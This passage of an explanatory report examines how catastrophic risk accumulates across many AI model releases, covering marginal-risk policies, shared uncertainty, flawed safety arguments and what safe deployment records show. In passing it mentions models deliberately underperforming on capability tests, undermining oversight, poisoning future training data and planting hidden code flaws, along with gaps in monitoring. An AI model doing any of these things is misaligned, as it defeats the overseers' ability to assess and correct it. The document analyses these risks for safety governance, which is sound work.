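Measured against the pre-AI baseline, the second model increases risk by 0.2 points, which is not below the limit, so the series stops there. These figures can't be added, because each one includes the risk of all the earlier models, and their sum is about 25 times the true increase. The post-AI figures add up to the true increase, but every model stays below the limit and can be released. A developer that published both would give regulators the pre-AI figure for judging each release and the post-AI figure for the running total.

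Suppose instead that each model brings a separate 0.1% chance of escaping human control. The fiftieth model, measured alone against a world without AI, still adds only 0.1 percentage points of risk, so all fifty pass whichever baseline the developers use. But the total risk rises to 4.9%. Testing one model at a time cannot detect this growth, because it comes from the number of models.

### Comparisons with competitors

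Some companies take their competitors' models as the baseline when deciding on their own safeguards. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, reviewed the thirteen safety policies that existed in October 2025 and found that at least six referred, openly or by implication, to this kind of comparison.

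| Company | How its policy used the comparison in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones, because the added risk "attributable to us would be small" |
| OpenAI | It could adjust its safeguards in a similar case if this "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm" |
| Google DeepMind | It might relax security for a model without "capabilities meaningfully different" from public models with weaker security |
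| Meta | A model was critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not happen without "this particular model" |
| Microsoft | It considered the "marginal capability uplift" over available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | It looked for "material 'uplift'" beyond public research and existing tools |

OpenAI's further conditions were that it would announce any such change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic, which has since replaced the policy quoted here, promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to press the US government for regulation. None of the quoted phrases has a number attached, so "small" and "not meaningfully" are as open to interpretation as "very low".

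Marginal risks measured against competitors may not add up to the total risk. Suppose two companies offer equally dangerous models, and there is a 1% chance that somebody uses one or the other to cause a catastrophe. Withdrawing either model alone would change nothing, because the other would remain available, so both marginal risks are zero even though the total risk is 1%. The telescoping sum avoids this error by counting the models in order, so that the first adds one percentage point and the second adds none. The opposite error occurs if a catastrophe requires both models together. Withdrawing either one would then remove the whole 1% risk, so the marginal risks add up to 2%.

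Meta's criterion has the same weakness. If either of two models would make a catastrophe possible, neither is the "particular model" without which it could not happen. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who contracts mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after working in five mines. If exposure in any two of the mines is enough to cause the disease, each mine owner can argue that the worker would have become ill anyway. Courts in some countries would still hold every owner liable.

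Companies may also misjudge the comparison. To justify lowering its safeguards, a company has to know how capable the other model is, how well its developer protects it, and how the change would affect the total risk. Developers struggle to assess capability even in their own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with stronger protections before it had established whether the model had passed the threshold that required them.

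Williams and colleagues argue that even a perfect comparison would leave the total unchanged only in special cases. Misuse risk would stay the same only if malicious users knew about the riskier model, could switch to it easily, and gained nothing from using two models together. Accidents such as harmful medical advice increase with the number of people who use poorly protected models. In their example for loss of control, a risky model has a 1% chance of causing such an event, and a second one like it could double the probability.

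The brief describes two ways in which standards could decline. One company might abandon its safeguards and others quickly follow, so that the least careful developer sets the standard for all. Or many companies might each make a small, defensible reduction without anyone noticing the total decline. The second case is like the fifty-release example, except that developers weaken safeguards instead of adding capabilities. The brief presents both as plausible but doesn't claim that either has happened.

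### The case for marginal risk

Williams and colleagues nevertheless call marginal risk a sensible approach in general, but they object to using competitors as the baseline. A company deciding whether to release a model controls only the difference the release makes. If a model has an absolute risk of 1%, but its users would otherwise turn to one almost as dangerous, withholding it might lower the total risk by only 0.01 percentage points. The absolute figure alone would then overstate the effect of withholding the model a hundredfold.

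Marginal risk is also easier to estimate. Developers have little evidence for the absolute probability of a catastrophe, but they can test whether people complete a task better with a new model than with an old one. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) make a related argument in *MARIA*. When an organisation wants to replace an existing process with an AI system, they propose estimating the difference between the two, because the true outcomes needed to count either one's errors often arrive late, are too expensive to collect, or never become known.

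European transport regulation has a principle called GAMAB, a French abbreviation for "globally at least as good", which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the best existing one. This works well when the new system replaces the old one, as new signalling does on a railway line. But AI models often stay in use alongside their successors, so a model that is no more dangerous than the last one can still add to the total risk.

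The forum post *Marginal risk is BS* rejects marginal risk as an excuse for continuing to build dangerous systems. Its author imagines a badly secured laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. The example is strong because accidents at different laboratories are separate events. With a dozen such laboratories, the chance that at least one would start a pandemic in a given month would be 11%, and each would be responsible for its own share whatever the others did. The author doubts that other fields use marginal risk to justify such dangers, but Williams and colleagues report that biosecurity researchers occasionally reason this way. If several laboratories already work with a virus, regulators may see little added risk in one more. Williams and colleagues also note that those laboratories work under strict oversight, while AI companies do not.

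### The European Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI applies its acceptance criteria to one model at a time. A company that signs it must explain how it will decide whether a model's "systemic risks" (the AI Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models) are acceptable. The company judges each kind of risk from the model, then the model's overall risk. The Code sets no limit on the combined risk from a company's successive models, or from all companies' models together.

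The Code is also unclear about how far companies can compare their models with competitors' models. Williams and colleagues read it as allowing such comparisons for security measures, which protect a model against theft, when the other model's weights are already public. They find the text ambiguous for safety measures, which govern how a model behaves and what people can do with it. A strict reading would rule out the argument that another company's model is just as dangerous, but the Code would still not limit total risk. If every signatory accepted an absolute risk of 0.1% per model, thirty releases a year would all comply and together carry an annual risk of just under 3%.

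## What shared uncertainty does to the total

A hidden weakness in developers' training methods or safety tests would probably affect many of their models at once. The cumulative risk therefore depends on both the size of each release's risk and how those risks are connected. Two limits on the cumulative risk hold even when nobody knows the connections.

The cumulative risk is at least the largest per-release probability, because a catastrophe from the riskiest release is a catastrophe in the series. By the union bound, it is at most the sum of the per-release probabilities. For 300 releases at 0.1% each, the total is therefore between 0.1% and 30%. The two artificial cases described earlier, the hidden fact and the boxes, fall at these two ends, so nobody can narrow the range without knowing more about the releases. If 299 releases carried 0.01% each and one carried 2%, the limits would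 be 2% and 4.99%. The range gets narrower as more of the risk is concentrated in one release.

### One unknown behind every release

Suppose there is a 10% chance that current safety methods do not work on models of this kind, in which case every release carries a 1% risk. Otherwise, no release carries any risk. The average risk per release is then 10% × 1% = 0.1%, the same as in the running example.

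If the methods fail, the risk over 300 releases is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95.1%. If they work, it is zero. The cumulative risk is therefore 10% × 95.1% = 9.5%. Compounding the average, which means putting 0.1% into the product formula 300 times, gives 25.9%, almost three times as much. (The formula gives the right answer with conditional probabilities, which fall after each safe release.)

| Number of releases | Cumulative risk with the shared unknown | Result of compounding the 0.1% average |
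|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 30 | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| 150 | 7.8% | 13.9% |
| 300 | 9.5% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 10.0% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | 10.0% | 95.0% |

The middle column can never exceed 10%, because that is the chance that the methods fail. The last column approaches 100%.

If releases would continue after a catastrophe, the expected number of catastrophes over 300 releases is 0.3 in both columns. When at least one happens, the average number is about 1.2 if releases are independent and about 3.2 with the shared unknown. The shared unknown concentrates the same expected number in fewer cases, so the cumulative risk, which is the probability of at least one catastrophe, is lower. The expected harm is the same, so the lower cumulative risk is only good news if the first catastrophe would stop further releases.

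### Why the average overstates the total

The cumulative risk, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, is concave in *p*, rising steeply at first and then flattening. For 300 releases, raising *p* from zero to 0.1% adds 25.9 percentage points to the cumulative risk. Raising it from 0.9% to 1% adds only 1.7 points, because a catastrophe is already likely at 0.9%.

The average of a concave curve's values is never more than the curve's value at the average input (Jensen's inequality). In the example, the two possible values are 0 and 95.1%. At *p* = 0.1%, the straight line between them is at 9.5%, while the curve is at 25.9%.

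The gap grows with the number of releases because the curve bends more sharply. For one release, the formula is *p*, which is a straight line, so there is no gap. For a short series, the gap is roughly *N*(*N* − 1)/2 times the variance of *p*, a measure of how widely its possible values are spread. The variance in the example is 0.000009, which gives a gap of about 0.39 percentage points for 30 releases, compared with an exact gap of 0.35.

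This rule requires the unknown factor to shift every release's risk in the same direction. If it made some releases more dangerous and others safer, the true total could be slightly higher than the compounded total, as in the boxes case.

### How many releases share the unknown

Uncertainty about *p* changes the total only if releases share it. If each release had its own 10% chance of carrying a 1% risk, the total would be 25.9%, the same as if each carried a known risk of 0.1%. The table shows some cases between fully shared and fully separate uncertainty.

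| Releases that share one unknown | Cumulative risk over 300 releases |
|---|---|
| None (a separate unknown for each release) | 25.9% |
| The 30 releases of each year | 23.2% |
| The 50 releases of each of six developers | 21.5% |
| All 300 | 9.5% |

Developers use similar training methods, so the most important unknowns are probably shared across companies. But methods change, and a weakness in this year's models may be gone by the end of the decade. The real total should lie between the totals for fully shared and fully independent uncertainty.

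Nuclear engineers face a similar choice when they study earthquakes, which shake every part of a plant at once. Korlapati, Mehta and Isbiliroglu, of the engineering company Rizzo International, report that earthquake risk studies have long treated components as either fully independent or fully dependent, or used the weakest component to represent a group. They warn that these shortcuts can bias the results, and they work on methods for partial dependence.

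One possible shared unknown for AI is how much safety research reduces risk. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a company that divides its computing power among customers, research on more capable models and safety research. In this setup, lessons from safety research lower the hazard of every later model. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so Gan bases the figures on judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

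In Gan's scenario, the final model would carry 57 times the permitted monthly hazard without protection. At the productivity Gan assumes, putting all computing power into safety research for about 17 months would bring the hazard down to the limit. If safety research were half as productive, Gan's equations imply that the same 17 months would reduce the hazard only about 7.5-fold, leaving the final model at 7.5 times the limit. Every other model protected by that research would also be more dangerous than expected.

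### Weitzman's result on discount rates

Economists found the same pattern in discounting, which gives less weight to money in the distant future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a dollar in a hundred years is worth about five cents today. The discount factor is exp(−*rt*), where *r* is the rate and *t* is the time. The same formula gives the probability of surviving for time *t* at a constant hazard rate *r*.

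Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, showed that when nobody knows the right discount rate, analysts should average the discount factors, exp(−*rt*), rather than the rates. If 1% and 5% are equally likely, the average rate is 3%, but the single rate that gives the average factor is 2.8% over ten years, 1.7% over a hundred and 1.2% over three hundred. It keeps falling towards 1% because a distant dollar is worth almost nothing at 5%, so the 1% case accounts for nearly all of the average.

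Survival probabilities work the same way. In the two-state example, the chance of getting through 300 releases without a catastrophe is 90.5%, and 90 of those percentage points come from the case in which safety methods work. *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000) adds that the effect depends on the uncertainty persisting, so that a rate that is high now will probably stay high. For AI, the equivalent is an unknown that lasts from one release to the next. Freeman, Groom and Pizer report that the UK and French governments use discount rates that decline over time, and they trace this approach to Weitzman.

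The result also holds when there are more than two possible rates. *The Weitzman Premium on the Social Cost of Carbon* (2025) describes a later version by Weitzman in which the rate follows a gamma distribution, a smooth curve over all positive values. If the risk per release followed this distribution with the same average and variance as in the two-state example, the cumulative risk over 300 releases would be 13.5%, which is higher than the two-state figure of 9.5% but still about half of 25.9%.

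### Averages and best guesses

Compounding a single per-release risk estimate can also understate the total if the estimate is not an average. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends estimating AI risks in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, because there is too little data for precise probabilities. Suppose an analyst following this advice thinks per-release risks of 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% are equally likely, and that whichever is right applies to all 300 releases.

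The correct total is 31%, the average of the four cumulative risks. The average per-release risk is 0.28%, and compounding it gives 57%. The middle of the range, on a scale where each step is a factor of ten, is about 0.03%, and compounding that gives only 9%. This understates the total because most of the danger comes from the possibility that the risk is 1%, even though the analyst could reasonably call 0.03% her best guess. In the two-state example, the most likely per-release risk is zero, which would give a total of zero.

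Anyone who compounds a published risk figure needs to know whether it is an average over all the possibilities or only the most plausible value. Compounding an average makes the total too high when the uncertainty is shared across releases, while compounding the most plausible value usually makes it too low.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

A safety report might calculate a very low risk and be wrong, because of a false theory, an incomplete model or an arithmetic mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a report gives only the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. The full probability is

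P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at 1 in a million, but there is a 1% chance that its argument is flawed, in which case the risk would be 1 in 1,000. The report's estimate contributes 0.99 in a million to the overall risk and the possible flaw contributes 10 in a million, for a total of about 11 in a million. Even if the report had concluded that a catastrophe was impossible, the risk would still be 10 in a million, so a more precise calculation by the same method would barely lower it.

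The effect is large only when the stated risk is very small. Ord and his co-authors give the example of a stated risk of one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the estimate is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 risk if it is, the real risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the stated one. If the stated risk were 10%, the same correction would make almost no difference.

Flawed arguments are common enough for this to matter. Journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, according to one statistical model. Ord and colleagues treat this as a minimum, since many serious errors never lead to a retraction. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get drug doses wrong in about 1% to 2% of cases.

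"Probing the Improbable" uses the safety of particle colliders as its main example. Before physicists started a collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the US, an analysis put the chance that it would produce a form of matter that would consume the Earth below 2 in a billion per year. The analysis had around thirty steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, more than a million times the calculated upper limit on the risk.

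The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in its safety case. The case relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind. But people can only observe a planet that has survived, so they would see this evidence even if such disasters were common. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the argument and concluded that the risk was even lower, below one in a trillion per year. Correcting the flaw did not reveal a danger, but nobody could have known that beforehand.

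Ord and colleagues argue that when the stated risk is close to zero, a flaw in the argument behind it is more likely to mean that the true risk is higher than lower, because almost any other value is higher. They accept that doubts about the argument should lower an estimate close to 100%. They also argue that their reasoning does not forbid dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove that it is safe. There is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster.

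### One flawed method used for every model

A developer that uses one method to assess all its models will repeat any flaw in that method. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that a whole safety assessment may be invalid if assumptions about how a model behaves or how well its safeguards work prove false. They find that current assessments often do not record or justify these assumptions.

Suppose developers estimate the risk of each of the 300 releases at 1 in a million, which compounds to a total of 0.03%. If there is a 1% chance that the method behind these estimates is wrong for every model, in which case the risk of each release is 1 in 1,000, the total is 0.99 × 0.03% + 0.01 × 25.9%, or 0.29%. If every release had a separate argument with its own 1% chance of being wrong, the total would be 0.33%. The possibility of a flaw therefore raises the total about tenfold, while sharing the flaw across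 releases lowers it only slightly.

The best remedy is a second argument that does not depend on the first. Ord and colleagues praise a later study of whether the Large Hadron Collider, a more powerful machine near Geneva, could produce a dangerous black hole. The study argued that any black hole the collider made would evaporate at once. If it did not, it should also be unable to lose its electric charge, which a dangerous black hole would have to do. If both arguments failed, the survival of old, dense stars after the same kind of collision would show that the black hole would grow too slowly to matter.

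If two methods for assessing AI models each had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, both would be wrong only 0.01% of the time. The floor in the 300-release example would fall from 0.26% to 0.0026%. But two methods can have the same weakness. For example, two tests of a model's abilities would both fail if the model deliberately performed badly.

### The criticism of safety frameworks

AI companies' safety policies, often called frameworks, mostly contain no risk figures to correct in this way. Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that the policies still rely on unstated assumptions about risk. Their essay reviews the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as they stood in early 2025. It appears in a series of personal views published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned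 about the dangers of superintelligence.

Their main complaint is that none of the five companies estimates the risk from dangers it has not thought of. The policies list foreseeable routes to a catastrophe and set out how to guard against each. Meta's policy considered a scenario only if the company could identify a causal path to the catastrophe and simulate it. Failing to find such a path is some evidence, but not proof, that none exists. In 1954, expert American scientists who knew the stakes were high expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

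Anthropic's policy at the time came closest to addressing the problem. In it, the company promised a convincing case that no threat it had left out carried a substantial risk. But Collman and his co-authors note that the promise did not cover the combined risk of all the omitted threats. By the union bound, a hundred omitted threats with a risk of 0.01% each could add up to as much as 1%.

They also criticise the companies for neglecting false negatives, cases in which a test misses a dangerous capability. Suppose that 20% of new models have the capability and the test misses it one time in ten. About 2.4% of the models that pass will then have it. If the misses come from a blind spot in the test, the test will keep missing the capability in similar models. Collman and colleagues add that a model that has crossed one known threshold may well have crossed others that nobody has thought to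 define, because abilities tend to improve together.

They want companies to publish estimates of the total risk, how often their tests and safeguards fail, and the risk they are willing to accept. They would find even a rough guess useful, such as a 5% chance of catastrophe through unanticipated routes. The 5% is only an example, and it has no unit of exposure. If it applied independently to each release, a catastrophe over 300 releases would be almost certain, but if it described one gap shared by all of them, the total would be 5%. The second reading makes more sense, since a route nobody has anticipated is usually missing from every model's assessment.

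### How a defender can reply

A defender of the frameworks could say that a capability threshold only determines when to add safeguards, and that a model below it is not necessarily safe. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes capability tests as one indicator of risk, not a full assessment. This is a fair reply to the word "confidence" in the essay's title. But a company that releases a model still accepts whatever risk its tests missed, whether or not it has quantified that risk.

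Thresholds can also rest on a probability that does not appear in the rule. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) gives a fictional example in which a model that scores 60% on a test of hacking skills requires a stated level of security, chosen to keep the risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. But a company that worked this way could publish the 1%, so the reply is a better defence of thresholds than of keeping the figures private.

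A third reply is that any published number would be unreliable. Beard, Rowe and Fox reviewed 67 published estimates of the likelihood of existential hazards and found no single best way to make them. Collman and colleagues answer that the purpose of publishing the numbers is to let others criticise them. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a related point using the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in 1986. The engineers who warned against the launch had no large statistical trials to rely on either, but somebody still had to decide whether to go ahead.

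The frameworks have changed since the essay. Anthropic's regular risk reports address some of the criticisms, though they still rate risks in words. Some companies also use safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Ziosi and colleagues describe safety cases for frontier AI as still at an early stage, with little guidance on how to use the results of risk analysis in them.

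The essay shows that the five policies contained no estimate of what they might have missed, but it does not show how large the missing risk is. Its writers believe superintelligence would probably end in disaster, but they say readers need not agree to see the gaps.

### Which published totals are too high or too low

Totals calculated by compounding an average risk many times are likely to be too high. This applies to the running example's 25.9% if the 0.1% is an average over possibilities that would affect every model. Gan converts a hazard of 1% a month, close to a limit proposed by the AI Futures Project, into a risk of about 11% a year. If the 1% came from a 10% chance that the true risk was 10% a month and a 90% chance that it was zero, the yearly total would be only 7.2%. The overstatement is usually larger over longer periods, so the conversion of 1% a year into 55% over a lifetime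 needs even more caution.

Forecasters who judge the total directly avoid this error because they can weigh good and bad scenarios before giving one number. Ord's one in six for this century, the expert panel's 2% by 2050, and the forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute collects from AI models are all direct estimates. The AI models' forecasts of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). When the institute asked each model to assume faster AI progress than it expected, forecasts for 2030 rose by a median factor of 1.42. The pace of progress is one example of a shared unknown because it affects all developers.

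Converting these totals back into a risk per release can produce the opposite error, a figure that is too low for the early releases. In the two-state example, a total of 9.5% over 300 releases converts to 0.033% each, but the first release has a 0.1% risk. The per-release figures calculated earlier from published forecasts may therefore be too low for the next few releases, unless most of the danger comes from later, more capable models.

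Totals are likely to be too low if they include only the dangers that analysts have listed, as step-by-step models of known attacks do. They are also likely to be too low if they compound a very small risk from a single line of argument, as a developer would by turning a "very low" rating into one in a million and multiplying it by 300. To claim a total below 0.1% over 300 releases, the developer would have to show that a shared flaw in its method was very unlikely or would do little harm. If the chance of a flaw were 1%, the combined risk from all 300 releases would have to stay below 10% even if the method were wrong, which means no more than about 0.035% per release.

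## What a run of safe releases shows

Developers have released dozens of frontier models, and none has led to a catastrophe. This record is evidence about risk that does not depend on any developer's method of estimating it. It is evidence against a large risk per release, but only very weak evidence against a small one.

### The rule of three

Suppose that *N* releases have all passed safely, and that each carried the same independent probability *p* of leading to a catastrophe. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* were large, the record would be an unlikely piece of luck. By convention, statisticians reject any value of *p* that would make the record less than 5% likely, so the highest value they cannot reject satisfies

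(1 − *p*)^*N* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *N* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small probabilities ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p*, so *Np* ≈ 3 and

*p* ≈ 3/*N*

Medical researchers call this the rule of three. If none of 1,500 patients in a drug trial has a bad reaction, they can be 95% confident that the drug harms fewer than 1 in 500 patients.

| Safe releases in a row | Highest *p* not excluded | Time needed at thirty releases a year |
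|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 1 year |
| 100 | 3% | 3 years and 4 months |
| 300 | 1% | 10 years |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 years |
| 90,000 | 1 in 30,000 | 3,000 years |

It would take more than a century of safe releases to show that the running example's 0.1% is too high. The 95% confidence level means that if *p* were above the limit, a clean record this long would occur less than one time in twenty. It does not mean that *p* has a 95% chance of being below the limit.

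A run of safe releases cannot by itself rule out a nearly certain catastrophe over the next, equally long run. After 300 safe releases, a *p* of 1% is still just within the limit, and another 300 releases at 1% each would have a 95% chance of causing a catastrophe. The same is true for any *N*, because the limit is defined as the risk per release that gives only a 5% chance of getting through *N* releases safely.

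The rule of three gives only an upper limit on *p*. A formula by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the probability that the next release ends in catastrophe as 1/(*N* + 2) after *N* safe releases, or 0.33% after 300. But the formula assumes that every value of *p* from 0% to 100% was equally likely at the outset, so it puts the risk of the very first release at 50%. Almost nobody thought the first chatbot was that dangerous, so a sensible estimate has to start from a more reasonable belief about *p*.

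### Revising a belief after each safe release

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a belief in light of evidence. In its simplest form, the new odds of a hypothesis equal the old odds multiplied by how likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how likely it is if the hypothesis is false.

In the earlier two-state example, the dangerous state has a 10% probability, or odds of 1 to 9, and every release in that state carries a 1% risk. A safe release is certain in the safe state and 99% likely in the dangerous one, so each safe release multiplies the odds of the dangerous state by 0.99. After thirty safe releases, the odds are 0.74 to 9, a probability of 7.6%. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a dangerous state in which each release carries a 0.1% risk.

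| Safe releases so far | Belief in the dangerous state (1% per release) | Risk of the next release | Belief in a dangerous state with 0.1% per release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 30 | 7.6% | 0.076% | 9.7% |
| 100 | 3.9% | 0.039% | 9.1% |
| 300 | 0.5% | 0.005% | 7.6% |

A year of safe releases barely changes the belief that each release carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, but ten years of them almost eliminate it. A 0.1% risk would take ten times as many safe releases to become equally implausible, so an analyst who fears a risk of that size has little reason to relax after a decade without a catastrophe.

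### When releases are not alike

Both calculations assume that every release carries the same risk, or at least that past releases resemble the next one. But risk may double every year, as on the path described earlier that starts at 0.001% per release. That path has almost a three in four chance of producing 300 safe releases in ten years. An observer using the rule of three would then conclude that *p* is below 1%, but by the twelfth year each release would carry a risk of 2%.

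Rising capability can produce such a path even if models behave better each year. In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's Mythos Preview seemed well aligned by the standards of language models, with fewer reckless or mistaken actions than earlier models. But he and Anthropic both point out that a more capable model is likely to be given more important work with less supervision, and that it can find new ways for things to go wrong. A safe record for models that mostly answered questions is weak evidence about models that run for hours with access to a company's computers.

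An analyst can count only similar models, but this shortens the record. Epoch AI's 33 models above 10²⁵ operations would give a limit of about 9% per release. Its 324 models above 10²³ would give a limit of about 0.9%, but most of those are much weaker than the models that worry people.

### Harm that has not arrived yet

A release that has caused no catastrophe so far may still cause one, since some harms, such as a biological attack, can take years to occur. In the rule of three, each release should therefore count only as a fraction, equal to the share of its risk that has already passed.

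Suppose a model's risk is spread evenly over the four years after release, and developers have released thirty models a year for two years. The sixty models are one year old on average, so only a quarter of their combined risk has passed. They count as fifteen safe releases, and the highest *p* not excluded is about 18%, compared with 5% if all sixty counted in full. The newest models, usually the most capable, contribute least to the record.

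### Records that only survivors can read

The worst catastrophes would leave nobody to record them. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that people who estimate such risks from history will underestimate them. ("Anthropic" here refers to the conditions for human observers and has nothing to do with the company.)

If a volcanic eruption in prehistory had a 50% chance of happening and would have left our ancestors a 10% chance of survival, then out of 1,000 such Earths, 500 would have no eruption and 50 would have an eruption that people survived. Only 50 of the 550 Earths with surviving people, or 9%, would have traces of an eruption that happened on half of the 1,000. The deadlier the event, the more survivors would underestimate its probability from their own history, and they would never find traces of an event that always kills everyone.

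This argument does not apply to AI releases, because people were already alive when the releases began. A safe record is therefore evidence about extinction risk, even though anyone left to read it would find it clean. Suppose there are 1,000 worlds like the two-state example, 100 of them dangerous, and the catastrophe is extinction. All 1,000 have people at the start. After 300 releases, people survive in about five of the dangerous worlds and all 900 safe ones, so only about 0.5% of surviving worlds are dangerous. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. A survivor who keeps her belief that her world is dangerous at 10%, reasoning that she was bound to see a clean record, is making a mistake, because she might not have survived to see one.

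Thomas (2024) argues more broadly in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that the anthropic shadow does not bias estimates of catastrophic risk from the historical record. This is harder to show for the distant past than for AI releases, because nobody was alive at the start. One way to reach the same conclusion there is to treat one's own existence as evidence for theories on which more people come to exist. Critics reply that this principle would also favour any theory on which the universe contains vastly more people, even with no other evidence for it.

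In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used humanity's 200,000 years of survival to estimate an upper limit on the natural risk of extinction. They concluded that the risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 per year and probably below 1 in 87,000. Only a species that has survived can study its own record, so they also tested whether this observer selection could affect the limits and found it unlikely. The limits cover natural disasters such as asteroids, not new technology.

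This problem does not arise for most of the catastrophes in the running example, because an event that killed a million people would leave billions to notice it. A more ordinary kind of selection may affect what the public learns about AI models. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's review of its report on Claude Opus 4.6 and of the later review by Jurkovic and colleagues. If developers used such vetoes, the published ones would be more favourable than the full set of reviews. METR was free to say throughout that it was conducting its review, so people could have noticed if the review never appeared.

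### How METR and Anthropic use the record

In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic's rating for Claude Opus 4.6, and said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new capability demonstrations. METR sent the review to Anthropic for a publication check on 4 March 2026, about a month after the model's release.

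A safe month after a release is good evidence against dangers that many users would soon encounter, such as a model that often attacks the systems it works with, but poor evidence against slower ones. If a risk is spread evenly over four years, one safe month counts as about one-fiftieth of a safe release. Several of the eight routes to catastrophe in Anthropic's report are slow by nature, including poisoning the training data of future models and planting hidden flaws in code for later models to use.

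The evidence also comes too late to inform the release decision. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report left out most of what the company had learned from Claude Opus 4's use after release, so that the same analysis could apply to later models before their release. METR's argument can be made only after a release. A company that planned to rely on deployment experience would need to release models in stages and state in advance what would make it stop.

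In its August 2026 report, Anthropic argues that experience with its earlier models suggests the newest ones are unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has detected. Its reasoning is that it trained the earlier models in similar ways and saw no such misalignment in them. This is one of four arguments the company gives for that conclusion.

This argument holds only if the earlier models were similar and Anthropic was likely to notice a problem. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the company's training methods make every model severely misaligned, and ten earlier models have shown no sign of it. If each misaligned model had a 50% chance of being caught, the ten clean results would lower the 10% to about 0.01%. If each had only a 5% chance, they would lower it to about 6%. Anthropic recognises this dependence, and argues separately that its models are unlikely to be good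 at undermining its oversight. However, that ability is likely to improve with each generation, which would make the most recent clean results the least informative.

Anthropic does not see everything its models do. In its review, METR recommended that the company extend monitoring of Claude Code, its programming tool, from 10% to nearly all use. At 10% coverage, a model that misbehaved ten times would have a 35% chance of going unnoticed every time, even if the monitor recognised every bad act it saw. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports that the documents Anthropic filed in October 2026 for its planned share sale acknowledge gaps in monitoring both inside and outside the company.

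Reviewers have also questioned whether successive models are alike. METR thought scale and training had changed too much between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 for the older model's good behaviour to give strong assurance about the newer one. It asked for experimental evidence that similar changes had left behaviour much the same. Anthropic's August report lists among its limitations that capabilities and behaviour "might change suddenly with scale". Such a change may already be under way in one area. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the July models posed a low catastrophic risk but had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

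The record gives both conclusions only modest support. METR reasonably used it to strengthen a judgement it had reached on other grounds. Anthropic's argument relies on the record more heavily. That argument is least reliable when a new model is much more capable than earlier ones, which is also when the company most needs it.

### Space shuttles and nuclear reactors

Two older technologies have both official risk estimates and enough accidents to check them against. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger disaster, wrote in an appendix to its report that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher figures came from working engineers and the very low ones from managers. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only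 one.

NASA flew 135 shuttle missions before retiring the fleet in 2011 and lost two, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, or about one flight in 68. If the risk per flight had been 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, the chance of exactly two losses would have been about 24%. At the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million. The engineers were roughly right, and the managers' estimate was too low by a factor of more than a thousand.

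The 24 successful flights before Challenger could not have settled the argument between the engineers and the managers. The chance of 24 successes was 79% if the engineers' estimate of the risk was right and almost 100% if the managers' was, so the record favoured the managers only slightly. By the rule of three, it ruled out only risks above about 12% per flight. Analysts at NASA later estimated that the risk was around one in ten on the earliest flights and fell to around one in ninety by the end as engineers corrected faults. NASA had been lucky, since the chance of 24 successes would have been only 8% if every flight had carried a one in ten risk.

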